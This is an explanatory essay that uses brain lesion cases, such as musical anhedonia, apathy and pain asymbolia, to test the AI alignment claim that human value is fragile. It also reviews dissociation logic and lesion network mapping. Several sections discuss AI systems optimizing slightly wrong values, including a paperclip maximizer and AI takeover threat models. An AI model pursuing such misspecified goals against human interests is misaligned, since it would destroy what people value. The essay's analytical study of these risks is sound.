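# What brain lesions show about whether human values are fragile

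## The claim that value is fragile and the kinds of loss that could test it

Value fragility is the claim that a future strongly optimized for slightly wrong values would be worth very little by the right ones. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to give artificial agents goals people would endorse. In its best-known version, the claim is that if one part of human value is left out of a powerful agent's goals, almost everything worth having will be lost. A brain lesion, which is a local area of destroyed or disconnected tissue, looks like a natural test on a much smaller scale, because it can take away a single feeling or motive and leave the rest of the person much as before.

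*When the feeling's gone* (Griffiths, Warren and colleagues, 2004) describes a radio announcer who had a stroke at 52. He used to relax after the night shift by listening to classical music, and Rachmaninov's preludes in particular put him into an intense altered state, a "transformation". The stroke took his speech and paralysed his right side. He recovered nearly all of his speech and movement over the following year, but Rachmaninov no longer affected him. Between 12 and 18 months after the stroke, he scored at least 27 out of 30 on each of six tests of melody, rhythm, metre and musical memory. He still enjoyed other parts of his life and showed no biological signs of depression.

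Griffiths and colleagues concede that nobody had measured his response to music before the stroke, so the only evidence of the loss is his own report. His report is believable because some people have much the same profile without a stroke. *The pleasurable urge to move to music is unchanged in people with musical anhedonia* (2025) is about people who get little pleasure from music but still enjoy food and sex.

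A man lost one thing he valued, and his life did not become worthless. Whether this is evidence against the claim that value is fragile depends on exactly what the claim covers.

### Three missing values

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the claim in a January 2009 blog essay, *Value is Fragile*. He wrote that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by goals that inherit, in reliable detail, human morals and "metamorals" (roughly, the standards by which people revise their morals). His picture of a good future is a strange one, a galaxy full of beings unlike humans who pursue pleasures he could never understand. If the inheritance fails, he expects a dull future, and his stock example is an agent that wants only paperclips and covers the universe with them.

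His three examples are subtler than the paperclip example. In each, a mind has nearly all of human value but lacks one part of it.

Yudkowsky argues that a mind without boredom would find a single superb experience and replay it until the end of time. Boredom here means wanting a steady trickle of novelty for its own sake. It is selective, since people do not tire of breathing but would tire of playing one video-game level forever, even if the colours changed slightly each time. Yudkowsky does not think every intelligent agent would get bored in this way. A learning agent splits its effort between looking for better options and using the best one found so far. An efficient agent searches only while the likely gain justifies the effort, then repeats the best option it has found. Humans evolved an appetite for novelty that once served other ends, and they now want novelty in itself, but an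 agent that lacks this desire has no reason to acquire it.

In another example, the mind wants the right feelings but does not care whether they are about anything real. It feels that it has made a discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. In the remaining example, an agent values everything humans value except subjective experience, so it makes real discoveries but no conscious being is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether such an agent is possible.

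Yudkowsky's claim is narrower than its reputation. He wrote that "not every single blow will shatter all value", and claims only that more than one possible blow would. The announcer's case therefore doesn't refute him, since nobody has proposed that the value of the future depends on enjoying Rachmaninov. A useful patient would have to lose something that Yudkowsky regards as critical. Elsewhere he has ranked sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most critical, though he doubts that anyone can draw up the full list properly. Such a patient might exist, because neurologists do meet people who say they are never bored, and people whose concern for others has dropped after damage to the frontal lobes.

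The 2009 essay openly offers little argument for its claim. Yudkowsky tells readers that the defence is spread across about three-quarters of his earlier posts. The essay itself relies mostly on the three examples and the reader's reaction to them.

### From three examples to a general claim

Those reactions vary. In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith noted that a fair number of people, including some of his friends, would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or a life of blissful feelings with no contact with reality. They might change their minds if they thought about it long enough. If they would not, the verdict "worthless" depends on who is judging.

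Carlsmith also passed on an objection from the researcher Katja Grace that the examples are very particular kinds of "slightly different". Each deletes an entire dimension of value, so they do not show that a small error in some other direction would be as bad. Yudkowsky has at times suggested that it would be, writing that if one starts to mutate an exact description of worthwhile happiness, the value of the result falls off rapidly.

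The closest thing Carlsmith could find to a general argument that value is fragile is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they optimize for it. Two sets of values, one right and one slightly wrong, favor much the same things in ordinary situations. But a very powerful optimizer searches far beyond those situations, where the two sets no longer agree. There, a top score on the wrong values is no evidence of how an arrangement of the universe scores on the right ones. One should then expect that arrangement to be about as good as one picked at random, which would not be worth much to most people. Carlsmith does not consider this argument conclusive, because it assumes that the two sets stop agreeing without establishing when or why.

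In a later essay, *Value fragility and AI takeover*, Carlsmith (2024) states the claim more generally. He proposes that if any two value systems, human or not, differ at least slightly, a future optimized intensely for one will be quite low in value according to the other. He separates this from the claim that two people with slightly different psychologies would still disagree after each had reflected as fully as they could. Either claim can be true without the other. A wide range of people might reach the same values on reflection, and yet intensely optimizing for slightly different values could be a disaster. Or people might go on disagreeing forever, but each could live happily in the other's ideal world. Carlsmith guesses that slightly different versions of one person would often arrive at the same values after reflection.

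After a lesion, a patient is, in a fairly literal sense, a slightly different version of the person they were before. Whether the two versions would agree on reflection is a question about convergence, and even a clear answer would not settle whether value is fragile.

Carlsmith also gives cases where value fragility fails. Someone who wants at least one paperclip to exist will be fully satisfied by an agent that makes as many as possible, though that agent would not be satisfied with just one. An agent that has some concern for how well things go according to another's values may promote those values along with its own. People who care mainly about preventing suffering have little to fear from a universe of paperclips, because it would contain no suffering.

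### Why the strength of optimization matters

Yudkowsky's essay doesn't make clear whether the damage requires extreme optimization, meaning the pursuit of a goal with enough power to push the world far outside ordinary conditions. Carlsmith thinks some extremity is important. He points out that the paperclip example hides this, because even weak optimization for paperclips produces very little that humans want. But paperclips are far from human values, and the claim is supposed to be about small differences.

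His better example is an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has a slightly skewed idea of each. In everyday work it would behave much like an AI with the right ideas. Something has to make the two behave differently, and the obvious candidate is a search through very unusual possibilities. He leaves open how strong that influence must be, and for which differences in their ideas.

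In the newest formal treatment, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) call an agent's values catastrophic if human value falls to its lowest possible level as the agent's optimizing power grows without limit. They prove that such values can pass some quite demanding tests of similarity to human ones. Winter Cross writes in an informal companion piece, *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, that the results show such values exist but leave open how often training would produce them. Some of the constructions are unnatural, such as a value function that matches the human one almost everywhere but has a thin spike at the worst possible state.

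The first serious difficulty in learning about value fragility from patients is that a person with brain damage pursues ordinary aims with ordinary means, and slightly different values should look alike under exactly those conditions.

### What "fragile" can mean

Writers on the subject use the word for at least three claims:

- A value is easy to damage in the brain.
- A person who lacks one value lives or acts badly.
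- A world optimized without one value is worthless.

Yudkowsky himself moves from one kind of loss to another. For most of his essay, he writes about the worth of the future shattering. Near the end, he warns that touching too hard in the wrong dimension will shatter the "physical representation" of human values. Here he is talking about something inside a brain or a machine, and he says it will not come back because nothing will remain that wants it back.

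One of these claims can be true when the other is false. Suppose a dozen places in the brain could each sustain an aversion to pain on their own. No small stroke would remove that aversion, so it would be sturdy in the brain, but a world optimized by an agent that never had it might still be horrible. Conversely, a single stroke ended the announcer's response to Rachmaninov, but a world without that response would be slightly worse.

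A lesion can directly test the claims about damage to the brain and about how a person lives. A scan shows where the damage is, an examiner can find out what the patient no longer cares about, and the family can describe what has changed at home. No patient can directly test the claim about an optimized world. The announcer has only one man's power, so his indifference to Rachmaninov won't stop other people from loving the music, recording it and playing it on the radio.

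Patients can provide indirect evidence about that larger claim, because the thought experiments assume that one component of value can be lost while the rest stays intact. If losing boredom always reduced curiosity and ambition too, no patient would fit the description "everything human except boredom." The fear would remain, however, because an engineer might still build such a mind through a specification error, which is a mistake or omission in the goals an agent is given or learns. The components of an artificial agent's values need not be separable in the same ways as those of a brain.

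How much a single loss matters depends on how the parts of value combine. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) defend a claim related to Yudkowsky's that does not depend on an AI with the wrong goals. They argue that even a future of abundance, free of obvious catastrophes, could lose most of its possible value through a single flaw, and they model value as a product of many factors. If value has ten parts, each scored from 0 to 1 and all at 1, losing one part entirely lowers the total from 10 to 9 when the scores are added, but from 1 to 0 when they are multiplied.

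If a patient gets along tolerably with one part of what people value missing, that is some evidence that the value of a single life is more like a sum of its parts, at least for that part. It is risky to extend this to a whole future, because a powerful optimizer that does not value something may use up, for other purposes, everything that could have supplied it, whereas a patient only goes without it.

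### Valuation, drive and affect

"Value" has so far covered several things that brain damage can separate. Valuation is registering how good or bad something is, as when someone thinks the novel on their bedside table would be good to read. Drive is the process that turns valuation into action without outside prompting, as when they pick up the novel on their own. Affect is the felt pleasant or unpleasant side of an experience, such as the pleasure of reading the novel.

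In most people, enjoying activities and being motivated to start them go together, so there is little reason to distinguish the two. *Brain mechanisms underlying apathy* (Le Heron, Holroyd and colleagues, 2018) includes an interview with a patient who had lost much of the motivation but could still enjoy things. The patient had disease of the brain's small blood vessels and had once read, sewn, knitted and run a busy house, but now mostly watched television. Asked what was preventing the reading, the patient answered "Absolutely nothing", and then, "I keep threatening to pick up a book". Yet the patient laughed about annoying a husband and enjoyed the cinema very much when a daughter arranged the trip.

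The patient's affect had plainly survived, but drive had not. Valuation is harder to judge. When the doctor asked whether the patient would like to do the old things again, part of the patient wanted to say yes and part could not be bothered. That answer might come from someone who still values sewing but cannot get started, or from someone who no longer finds sewing worth the effort.

Le Heron and colleagues similarly distinguish three brain systems: one that works out what things are worth, one that moves the body, and one that mediates between them and gets action going. The mediating system is close to what drive means here. They warn that these are unlikely to be separate units, and that one function probably blends into the next across neighbouring tissue. The distinction between drive and affect resembles the one reward researchers make between "wanting" and "liking". According to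 *A Cognitive-Behavioral Model of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* (2024), some researchers tie apathy more to wanting and depression more to liking, though the studies comparing apathy with loss of pleasure in Parkinson's are descriptive and rely on questionnaires.

These terms make it easier to compare Yudkowsky's imagined minds with patients. One, an agent that makes discoveries nobody enjoys, has valuation and drive but no affect. Another, which collects feelings of friendship and discovery, has plenty of affect but lacks the valuation of real friends and real discoveries.

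Five brain areas come up repeatedly in the lesion evidence. The insula, a region of cortex folded out of sight at the side of the brain, deals with pain, temperature, taste and the state of the internal organs. In *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping*, Parvizi, Quabs and colleagues (2026) stimulated it electrically in 50 surgical patients. Stimulating the back part mostly produced sensations of pain, heat and touch, while stimulating sites further forward produced visceral sensations and occasionally anxiety. The anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner face of the frontal lobes, helps turn the value of an outcome into action. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, help people learn what predicts a reward, form habits and start movements. The amygdala, a small structure inside each temporal lobe, has a well-established role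 in recognizing danger, for instance in other people's faces. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) is the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, and its activity tracks the worth of very different goods on something like a common scale.

A stroke can damage several brain areas at once. The announcer's damaged the left insula, the frontal lobe and the amygdala. Griffiths and colleagues concluded that the left insula takes part in the emotional response to music, which fits with brain scans of healthy listeners. But his case cannot show which of the three areas he needed to respond emotionally to Rachmaninov.

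## What a brain lesion can and cannot show about how a value is stored

The announcer's good scores on the six music tests matter as much as his loss. If he had also become unable to follow a melody, that could explain his indifference to Rachmaninov. Neuropsychologists call it a dissociation when brain damage leaves a person doing badly at one thing but normally, or nearly so, at another. Dissociations are their main evidence about which parts of the mind can work without which others.

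Lesions can provide stronger evidence than scans of healthy people that a brain region is necessary for a value. A scan can show that a region is active while someone enjoys music, but the activity might be a by-product. If the enjoyment stops when the region is destroyed, the region was probably necessary for it. Moore, Demeyere and colleagues (2023) recommend the method for this reason in *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research*. However, a single patient is rarely enough to establish that a region is necessary.

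### Single and double dissociations

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber set out the standard argument in 1955, and Davies (2010) reconstructs it in *Double Dissociation*. Damage to both temporal lobes makes it hard to tell visual patterns apart. Suppose the same patients can still tell shapes apart by touch. Teuber warned that this single dissociation might only mean that vision is more vulnerable than touch to damage there, so it doesn't establish that the damaged tissue serves vision and has nothing to do with touch. He also wanted to see a patient with damage somewhere else who had normal vision but poor touch. Together, the two patients make a double dissociation.

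The second patient passes the visual task and fails the supposedly easier one, which rules out the idea that the visual task is just harder. Teuber thought such a pair of patients was conclusive proof of two separate systems. Other neuropsychologists soon pointed out that the conclusion doesn't follow with logical certainty. Davies argues that it doesn't need to, because neuropsychologists reason as other scientists do. On his account, two separate systems would explain both patients' results well, which is a good reason to believe in them until someone offers a better explanation.

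*Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) describes a classic example from reading. One patient, KT, could read all regular words and made-up words but only 47% of irregular words, such as "pint", which break the usual spelling rules. Another patient, WB, could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Many psychologists concluded that readers have one system for applying spelling rules and another for looking up whole words.

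Researchers often classify dissociations by how well the spared ability survives, using a distinction from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice. In a classical dissociation, the patient performs normally on one task and poorly on the other. In a strong dissociation, the patient is below normal on both but far worse on one. *Patterns of linguistic and numerical performance in aphasia* applies both definitions by checking whether the gap between a patient's two scores is larger than the same gap in healthy people. This is difficult to do for values. The announcer had scores for melody and rhythm, but no standard test measures how much a person loves Rachmaninov.

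Associated deficits, where a patient loses two things together, are weaker evidence. One system may have supported both abilities, or a blocked artery may have killed tissue that held two unrelated systems side by side. Even a thousand patients who lost both abilities could not rule out the second explanation, whereas one patient who lost only one of them would show that the two are separable. The announcer lost his speech and his response to Rachmaninov in the same stroke. Had he died a week later, the two losses might have looked connected, but his speech came back and his response to music did not.

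Associations are still useful when they fit a pattern. *On the use of Different Methodologies in Cognitive Neuropsychology* gives the example of a patient who had similar trouble with words and pictures but not with language tasks that don't involve meaning. The patient had probably lost some knowledge of what things are, whether they were presented as words or pictures.

### What one patient can say about everyone else

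Neuropsychologists need some assumptions to infer how the normal mind works from a patient with brain damage, and Alfonso Caramazza spelled these out in the 1980s. One is that the mind has somewhat independent components. Another, which he called transparency, is that damage can remove components but doesn't create new ones, so whatever is left works much as it did before. A third, universality, is that all healthy people have the same basic components, though some components may work better in some people than in others.

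Caramazza also objected to averaging the scores of patients who share a diagnosis, because their damage may differ in ways that matter. This is why so much of the evidence consists of single cases. But conclusions from single cases depend heavily on universality, which is less secure for values than for reading. For example, some healthy people have never got much pleasure from music. If healthy people differ in which values they have, or in how those values depend on one another, then one patient's loss is weaker evidence about other people.

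A single dissociation can help show whether minds like the ones Yudkowsky imagines are possible, even without a theory of the mind's components. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater makes a similar point about models of reading. He argues that double dissociations cannot reveal the mind's modules in general, but that even a single dissociation is powerful evidence if whole classes of model cannot reproduce it. Similarly, one well-documented patient who never got bored but was still curious would show that the two don't always go together, whether or not boredom has its own place in the brain. Much more evidence is needed to show where a value is stored, or that nothing else could take over its function.

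### How a dissociation can mislead

After brain damage, one ability may survive while another is lost because the first is easier. In 1930 the psychologist Karl Lashley reported that rats had serious trouble with a complex maze once they had lost more than 15% of their cortex, wherever the damage was. They had no trouble with a simpler maze even after losing up to 50%. A rat missing 30% of its cortex would therefore show a dissociation between the two mazes, but this wouldn't show that rats have separate brain systems for hard and easy mazes. The same could be true of values. If a patient has become tactless but would never hit anyone, the reason may be that tact requires more of the same machinery than refraining from violence does, rather than that the patient has lost a separate "tact" component.

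A double dissociation usually solves this problem, but not always. Suppose patient A scores 80 on task 1 and 60 on task 2, while patient B scores 20 on task 1 and 40 on task 2. This looks like a double dissociation because A does better on task 1 than on task 2 and B does the reverse, but A outscores B on both tasks. As Bullinaria explains, both tasks could depend on a single resource if A has more of it left and its loss impairs task 1 more than task 2. It is safer to infer separate resources when A outscores B on one task and B outscores A on the other.

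A more fundamental objection is that damage can impair either of two abilities more than the other even when neither has its own module. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, trained a neural network to get from the spelling of a word to its meaning, then damaged it. Damage to the connections near the spelling end mostly hurt abstract words, while damage to a set of connections that corrects errors in meaning mostly hurt concrete words. Neither set was a module for abstract or concrete words, since both took part in reading every word. Random damage to either set could even produce either deficit.

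Bullinaria replies that the disagreement with Plaut is largely about terminology. In his work with Chater, networks that spread every task across all their units produced only single dissociations, as long as the networks were large enough that no single unit acted as a module. Regular words survived damage better than irregular ones because many similar words had trained the same connections. But he also found that frequent irregular words and rare regular words can show a strong double dissociation in a network with no modules, because frequency protects the irregular words and regularity protects the rare ones.

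Chance can also produce striking cases. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism and argued that they were just the tails of a bell curve. If researchers randomly damage a network enough times, a few runs will hurt one ability far more than another. This is a particular worry for rare syndromes, because patients with unremarkable mixtures of symptoms seldom become famous case reports.

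Even when the brain has distinct parts, damage to one can change how the others behave. In *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain* (1994), the psychologist Martha Farah criticized what she called the locality assumption, that undamaged parts go on working as they did before. In a highly interactive system, a part that has lost its usual input may behave differently, so a symptom may reflect what the rest of the brain does without the missing tissue. Plaut (1994) replied, in *Parallel Distributed-Processing Challenges the Strong Modularity Hypothesis, Not the Locality Assumption*, that interactive networks are a problem for the idea of strictly separate modules rather than for the locality assumption.

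A lesion can also have effects far from the damaged tissue. People with spatial neglect ignore one side of the world, and sometimes leave half the food on a plate. Neglect can follow a stroke deep in the brain, and *Spatial neglect after subcortical stroke may reflect cortico-cortical disconnection* (2025) suggests that the cause may be broken links between intact areas of cortex. So a lesion that abolishes a value may have cut a connection the value depended on, rather than destroyed the place where it was stored.

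Finally, patients recover and find workarounds. Davies points out that this is compatible with Caramazza's transparency assumption, because a patient may use old components in a new way without growing new ones. For example, someone who no longer feels sorry for a friend in hospital may still visit because they remember that patients like visitors. Bullinaria adds that relearning can alter the pattern of deficits, so modelers need to retrain their damaged networks before comparing them with patients. *Systemic neuropsychology* (2026) treats compensation as a possible source of double dissociations, since a brain that reorganizes to protect one ability may weaken another. The timing of the tests therefore matters. Griffiths and colleagues tested the announcer at least a year after his stroke, so a year of recovery had not repaired his loss.

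### Copies and alternatives

Compensation is easier if the brain already has a backup. The two kinds of backup, redundancy and degeneracy, fail in different circumstances. Redundancy means that several copies of the same structure do the same job, like a spare tyre. Degeneracy means that structurally different parts can do the same job, though each may also do other jobs, as when a person with a flat tyre takes the train.

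The biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally popularized the idea of degeneracy in 2001. According to *Multistability and metastability*, their examples ranged from the genetic code to conversation, where the same message can be put in endless ways. In the nervous system, *Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes two simulated circuits that produce the same rhythm although their ion channels and synapses have quite different properties. The alternatives often differ in side effects. For example, cells can make ATP, their main fuel, by two chemical routes, and *A probabilistic and context-dependent cell culture modelling framework for regulatory toxicology* (2026) notes that the choice affects efficiency and waste products.

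In 2002 Cathy Price and Karl Friston applied degeneracy, the idea that several brain systems can each be sufficient for the same task, to patients with brain damage. If a task has several such systems, a patient will fail at it only when all of them are damaged. So passing the task doesn't show that the damaged tissue was irrelevant. With values, a patient relying on a surviving system might also behave the same way for a different reason, such as visiting a sick friend out of duty rather than sympathy.

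Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman proposed ways to measure both properties in 1999. Their measures use information theory, and *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* sets out the two basic quantities:

H(O) = −Σ p(o) log₂ p(o)

MI(S; O) = H(S) + H(O) − H(S, O)

O is the system's output, and p(o) is the probability that the output is in state o. H(O) is the entropy of the output, which is how unpredictable it is, in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. S is a set of the system's parts, and H(S, O) is the entropy of those parts and the output taken together. MI(S; O) is their mutual information, or how much one learns about the output by knowing the state of those parts. To check that the parts influence the output and don't just vary with it, an experimenter injects random noise into the parts and measures how much of it reaches the output.

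Redundancy, R, is then the information from each part separately, added up, minus the information from all the parts together:

R = Σ MI(Xᵢ; O) − MI(X; O)

X is the whole set of n parts, and Xᵢ is one of them. If the parts have the same effects on the output, the sum counts those effects repeatedly and R is large. Degeneracy, D, looks at groups of every size:

D = Σ [⟨MI(Xₖ; O)⟩ − (k/n) MI(X; O)]

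Here Xₖ is a group of k parts, the angle brackets mean an average over all groups of that size, and the sum runs from k = 1 to n. If each part contributed separate information, half of the parts would supply half of the information on average. D is large when groups supply more than their proportional share.

Suppose a system has two parts, A and B, each of which is either on or off, and its output is on if either part is on. If an experimenter switches A on and off at random while B stays off, the output copies A, so it carries 1 bit of information about A. The same is true for B. If both switch at random, the output is on three-quarters of the time, and its entropy is 0.81 bits. So R is 1 + 1 − 0.81, or 1.19 bits. If the output instead requires both parts to be on, switching one while the other stays off does nothing, and R is 0 + 0 − 0.81, or −0.81 bits. R is negative because the parts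 together have an effect that neither has alone.

With only two parts, D is always half of R, so it adds no information beyond R. It becomes informative in larger systems, where parts can overlap in some of their effects and differ in others. According to the review *Degeneracy*, Tononi and colleagues found that in simulated networks, more degeneracy always came with much more complexity. Complexity was low both when neurons fired independently and when they all fired together.

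Nobody can apply these measures to a patient's values. The number of groups doubles with each added part, so 20 parts make more than a million groups, and *Algorithmic Perspectives of Network Transitive Reduction Problems* notes the lack of efficient ways to compute such measures for large networks. The measures also compare the effects of many groups of parts, while a lesion study usually shows the effect of only one group per patient.

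### Two routes and a shared input

Suppose a father gets up at night to comfort his crying baby. He finds the crying unpleasant (A), and he believes a father should comfort his child (B). Either alone is enough to get him out of bed, but both depend on his hearing the baby (C).

Other behaviors need two things at once. To read a novel, a person has to think it worth reading (A) and get started (B). The table shows what happens to the behavior under each arrangement.

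| Arrangement | Lesion at A | Lesion at B | Lesions at A and B | Lesion at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either route is enough | Survives | Survives | Lost | No shared input |
| Both are needed | Lost | Lost | Lost | No shared input |
| Either route is enough, but both depend on C | Survives | Survives | Lost | Lost |

A researcher who studies one lesion at a time can go wrong in every row of the table. When either A or B is enough to produce a behavior, a patient with damage only at A behaves normally, and the researcher concludes that A has nothing to do with the behavior. A colleague whose patient has damage only at B draws the same conclusion about B, so together they rule out both of the areas that produce the behavior.

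When a behavior needs two brain regions, damage to either one abolishes it. The damaged region may therefore hold only part of what the behavior requires, even though the researcher concludes that the value is stored there. For example, damage that removed only a person's drive to read a novel would stop the reading, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the person no longer thinks the novel is good.

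When A and B share an input, C, a researcher can make two opposite mistakes. If the damage is at A or B, the behavior survives, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that no single injury could remove it. If the damage is at C, the behavior disappears, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that C contains the value and that there was never a backup. The father who has gone deaf still dislikes the sound of crying and still believes in comforting his child. If someone wakes him and tells him the baby is crying, he may well get up.

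Researchers can avoid the first mistake by studying people with damage to several candidate areas at once. Such patients are rare, but one, known as Roger, lost most of the insula, anterior cingulate cortex and amygdala on both sides and still found pain unpleasant. For hunger, pleasure and fear, researchers can look for backups more systematically in animals, because researchers can choose where to make the lesions.

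### Mapping networks instead of places

Patients with the same symptom often have damage in different places. For instance, lesions outside the hippocampus, the structure best known for its role in memory, can cause amnesia (*The return of the lesion for localization and therapy*). The reverse is also common. Damage to a single region can produce quite different symptoms (*Using causal methods to map symptoms to brain circuits in neurodevelopment disorders*).

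Since 2015, researchers have used lesion network mapping to look for what the scattered lesions have in common. *Functional and structural lesion network mapping in neurological and psychiatric disorders* gives the hypothesis that damage anywhere in a symptom's network can cause the symptom. Researchers mark where each patient's lesion is, then use brain scans of healthy people at rest to find regions whose activity rises and falls with activity at the lesion site. Regions linked to most of the patients' lesions make up the proposed network.

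This method could be useful when A and B are both necessary. Patients with damage to either would have the same symptom, and the method might identify the network that connects the two. It is less useful for finding backups, because people whose lesions don't affect their behavior usually won't be in a study of people with the symptom.

In January 2026, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues raised a serious problem with the method in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*. They noticed that published maps for conditions as different as addiction, migraine and schizophrenia looked much alike. They reanalyzed 102 maps and found that each overlapped strongly with 24 others on average.

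Van den Heuvel and colleagues explain this mathematically. Let M be a table with one row for each patient, marking which brain regions the lesion covers, and let F be a table of how strongly each region's activity correlates with every other region's in healthy people. The network map is essentially M × F, added up over the patients. F is the same in every study that uses the same set of healthy scans, and the lesions only select rows from it. If 1,000 patients each had a lesion in a different one of 1,000 regions, the method would select every row once, and the map would show how connected each region is to the rest of the brain, whatever condition the patients had. They found that 20 to 25 scattered lesions, a typical number for such studies, are enough to approximate that map fairly closely.

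They also tried the method on lesions that had disrupted people's sense of agency, the feeling of controlling their own actions. When they replaced the real lesion locations with random ones, the new maps typically had a correlation of 0.84 with the original map, where 1 would be a perfect match.

This matters for the study of values because the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and parts of the frontal cortex, which appeared in as many as 74% of the maps, are also among the areas that researchers most often connect with pain and motivation. A map that links some loss of feeling to the insula may be right, but the method might have produced much the same map for an unrelated condition such as stuttering.

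Askham (2026), in *'Overdue' debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, reports that Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, two of the method's leading users, responded quickly by reanalyzing their data and concluded that their findings were specific to each condition. They say the critics left out the step of comparing a map with maps from other disorders. Van den Heuvel doubts that extra tests can fix a method that draws every network from the same table. František Váša, a neuroscientist at King's College London who was on neither team, takes a middle position because the critique did not show that the maps contain no specific information. He also points to a 2020 study in which the method failed to predict patients' deficits after stroke.

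The most useful reply so far is a stricter test. In *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) moved each set of lesions to random positions 10,000 times, without changing their sizes or shapes, and kept only the regions where the real lesions did better than the random ones. This makes it harder for well-connected regions like the insula to pass. The test left sensible networks for visual deficits, amnesia and stuttering, but none for migraine or for lesions that the researchers had mixed together from different disorders. In an earlier, similar test by van den Heuvel and colleagues, 70 of 78 maps did no better than random lesions.

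So some of the maps probably contain real information, but a map that has not passed a test of this kind is weak evidence. The migraine data came from only 11 patients, and cases of selective loss of a value are often as scarce. Even a map that passes cannot establish which part of a network causes a symptom, because the method relies on correlations. The 2026 review *From Lesion Network Mapping in Humans to Causal Circuit Validation in Animals* stresses this limit and proposes testing the suspected circuits in animals.

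### Five questions to ask about a case

1. What exactly did the patient lose? "He stopped caring about music" could mean that he no longer enjoys it, no longer chooses to put it on or no longer thinks it worthwhile. Those are losses of affect, drive and valuation, and a case report may have tested only one of them.

2. How complete was the damage? Many brain structures come in pairs, and a stroke often hits only one side. If a value survives partial damage, the remaining tissue may be supporting it. If it disappears, the lesion may have cut a connection or destroyed a neighboring area too.

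3. What still worked, and by which route? A patient may do the same thing as before for a different reason, like the person who visits a sick friend out of duty. The behavior has survived, but the original value may not have.

4. How old was the patient when it happened? The announcer was 52 and had decades of listening behind him. An adult can fall back on habits and knowledge acquired with an intact brain, while a child may never acquire them, though a young brain may also have more room to reorganize.

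5. Who or what compensated? It may have been another part of the brain, a deliberate strategy or a relative. Le Heron and colleagues' patient, who could no longer get started on a book, still had evenings at the cinema because a daughter arranged them.

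## Pain asymbolia and whether the badness of pain can be lost alone

Pain asymbolia is a rare condition in which patients seem to recognize pain but are not bothered by it. If that description is right, brain damage can remove the badness of pain and leave the sensation. This would be a much bigger change to a person's values than the announcer's loss, because almost everyone minds being in pain, while many people never have the pleasure the announcer lost.

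### The first patients

The psychiatrists Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described the first case of pain asymbolia, in a woman, in 1928. When they pricked her palm, she jerked it slightly and said it hurt, but she also laughed and held the hand out further. She put her fingers in a flame and did not react to threats, though she still drank when she was thirsty. After her death, Schilder reported that the worst damage was around the supramarginal gyrus, low in the parietal lobe, and he believed this area was the key to the condition. Klein and Duval (2023), in *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?*, point out that the area lies over the insula, so a lesion of that size may well have reached the insula or the fibres running to it.

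In 1931 Schilder and Stengel reported on ten patients, one of whom pricked herself and jammed objects into her eyelids. In 1940 Stengel and R. E. Hemphill described a man who could hear speech but not understand it. He recognized the sound of a lorry's horn but did nothing, and the lorry almost ran him over.

The most careful study, *Asymbolia for pain* (Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda, 1988), described six patients, five with strokes and one with bleeding from an injury. It included only people who were alert and cooperative, had no dementia or psychiatric history, and could still perceive pain. The damage always included the insula, and was on the left side of the brain in four patients and on the right in two. Their indifference to pain covered the whole body even though the damage was on one side.

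In *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain*, Griffith and Kind (2023) list the tests that examiners used on patients with pain asymbolia. The examiners applied painful heat, pressed hard, bent joints too far, squeezed calf muscles and Achilles tendons, and pricked and pinched the skin. They also threatened the patients with slaps, punches and needles to the eyes. The patients barely flinched, if at all. Some laughed, and none got angry with the examiners.

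All six patients reacted weakly or not at all to threatening gestures, and five ignored spoken threats. They seemed unable to learn to protect themselves and unconcerned about this. Outside the laboratory, their failure to pull away sometimes led to serious injuries.

Berthier and colleagues also gave three of the patients electric shocks of increasing strength and asked them when the shock became painful and when it became intolerable. On average, the patients first called it painful at 5.1 milliamps, compared with 3.9 for five healthy people. The difference was not statistically significant, but a comparison this small could easily miss a real one. The gap between "painful" and "intolerable" was over 600% larger in the patients. Their bodies still responded to painful stimuli, with a faster heartbeat and normal sweating.

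### What the patients have lost

Nikola Grahek's book *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* made asymbolia famous among philosophers. Grahek thought that pain normally combines a sensation, which registers things like the place and strength of an injury, with an emotional component that makes the pain unpleasant and moves people to act. In asymbolia, he thought, damage to the back of the insula prevents the brain from joining the two, so patients still feel pain but have only the sensation, which he called "blunt" and "inert".

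This doesn't explain why someone would ignore a lorry. Klein argues in *What pain asymbolia really shows* that asymbolics have lost a general capacity to care about the integrity of their bodies. He thinks a pain is an order from the body, such as to keep weight off a sprained ankle, and that asymbolics still get the order but treat it as if it were meant for someone else.

In *Pains that Don't Hurt*, Bain (2014) agrees with Klein that the patients have stopped caring about injury. People who have never been able to feel pain still try to avoid injury, so losing only the unpleasantness of pain wouldn't explain why the patients don't dodge a hammer. But Bain thinks Klein has trouble explaining why the patients don't wince, and why they say the pain doesn't bother them, if it is as unpleasant as ever.

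Bain argues that pain is unpleasant because it presents damage to one's body as bad, and that damage can seem bad only to someone who cares about their body. He compares this to two people watching a rock fall towards a vase. Both can see that the rock will break the vase, but only the one who cares about it is afraid. Similarly, an asymbolic patient may feel that something is damaging a hand without the damage seeming bad.

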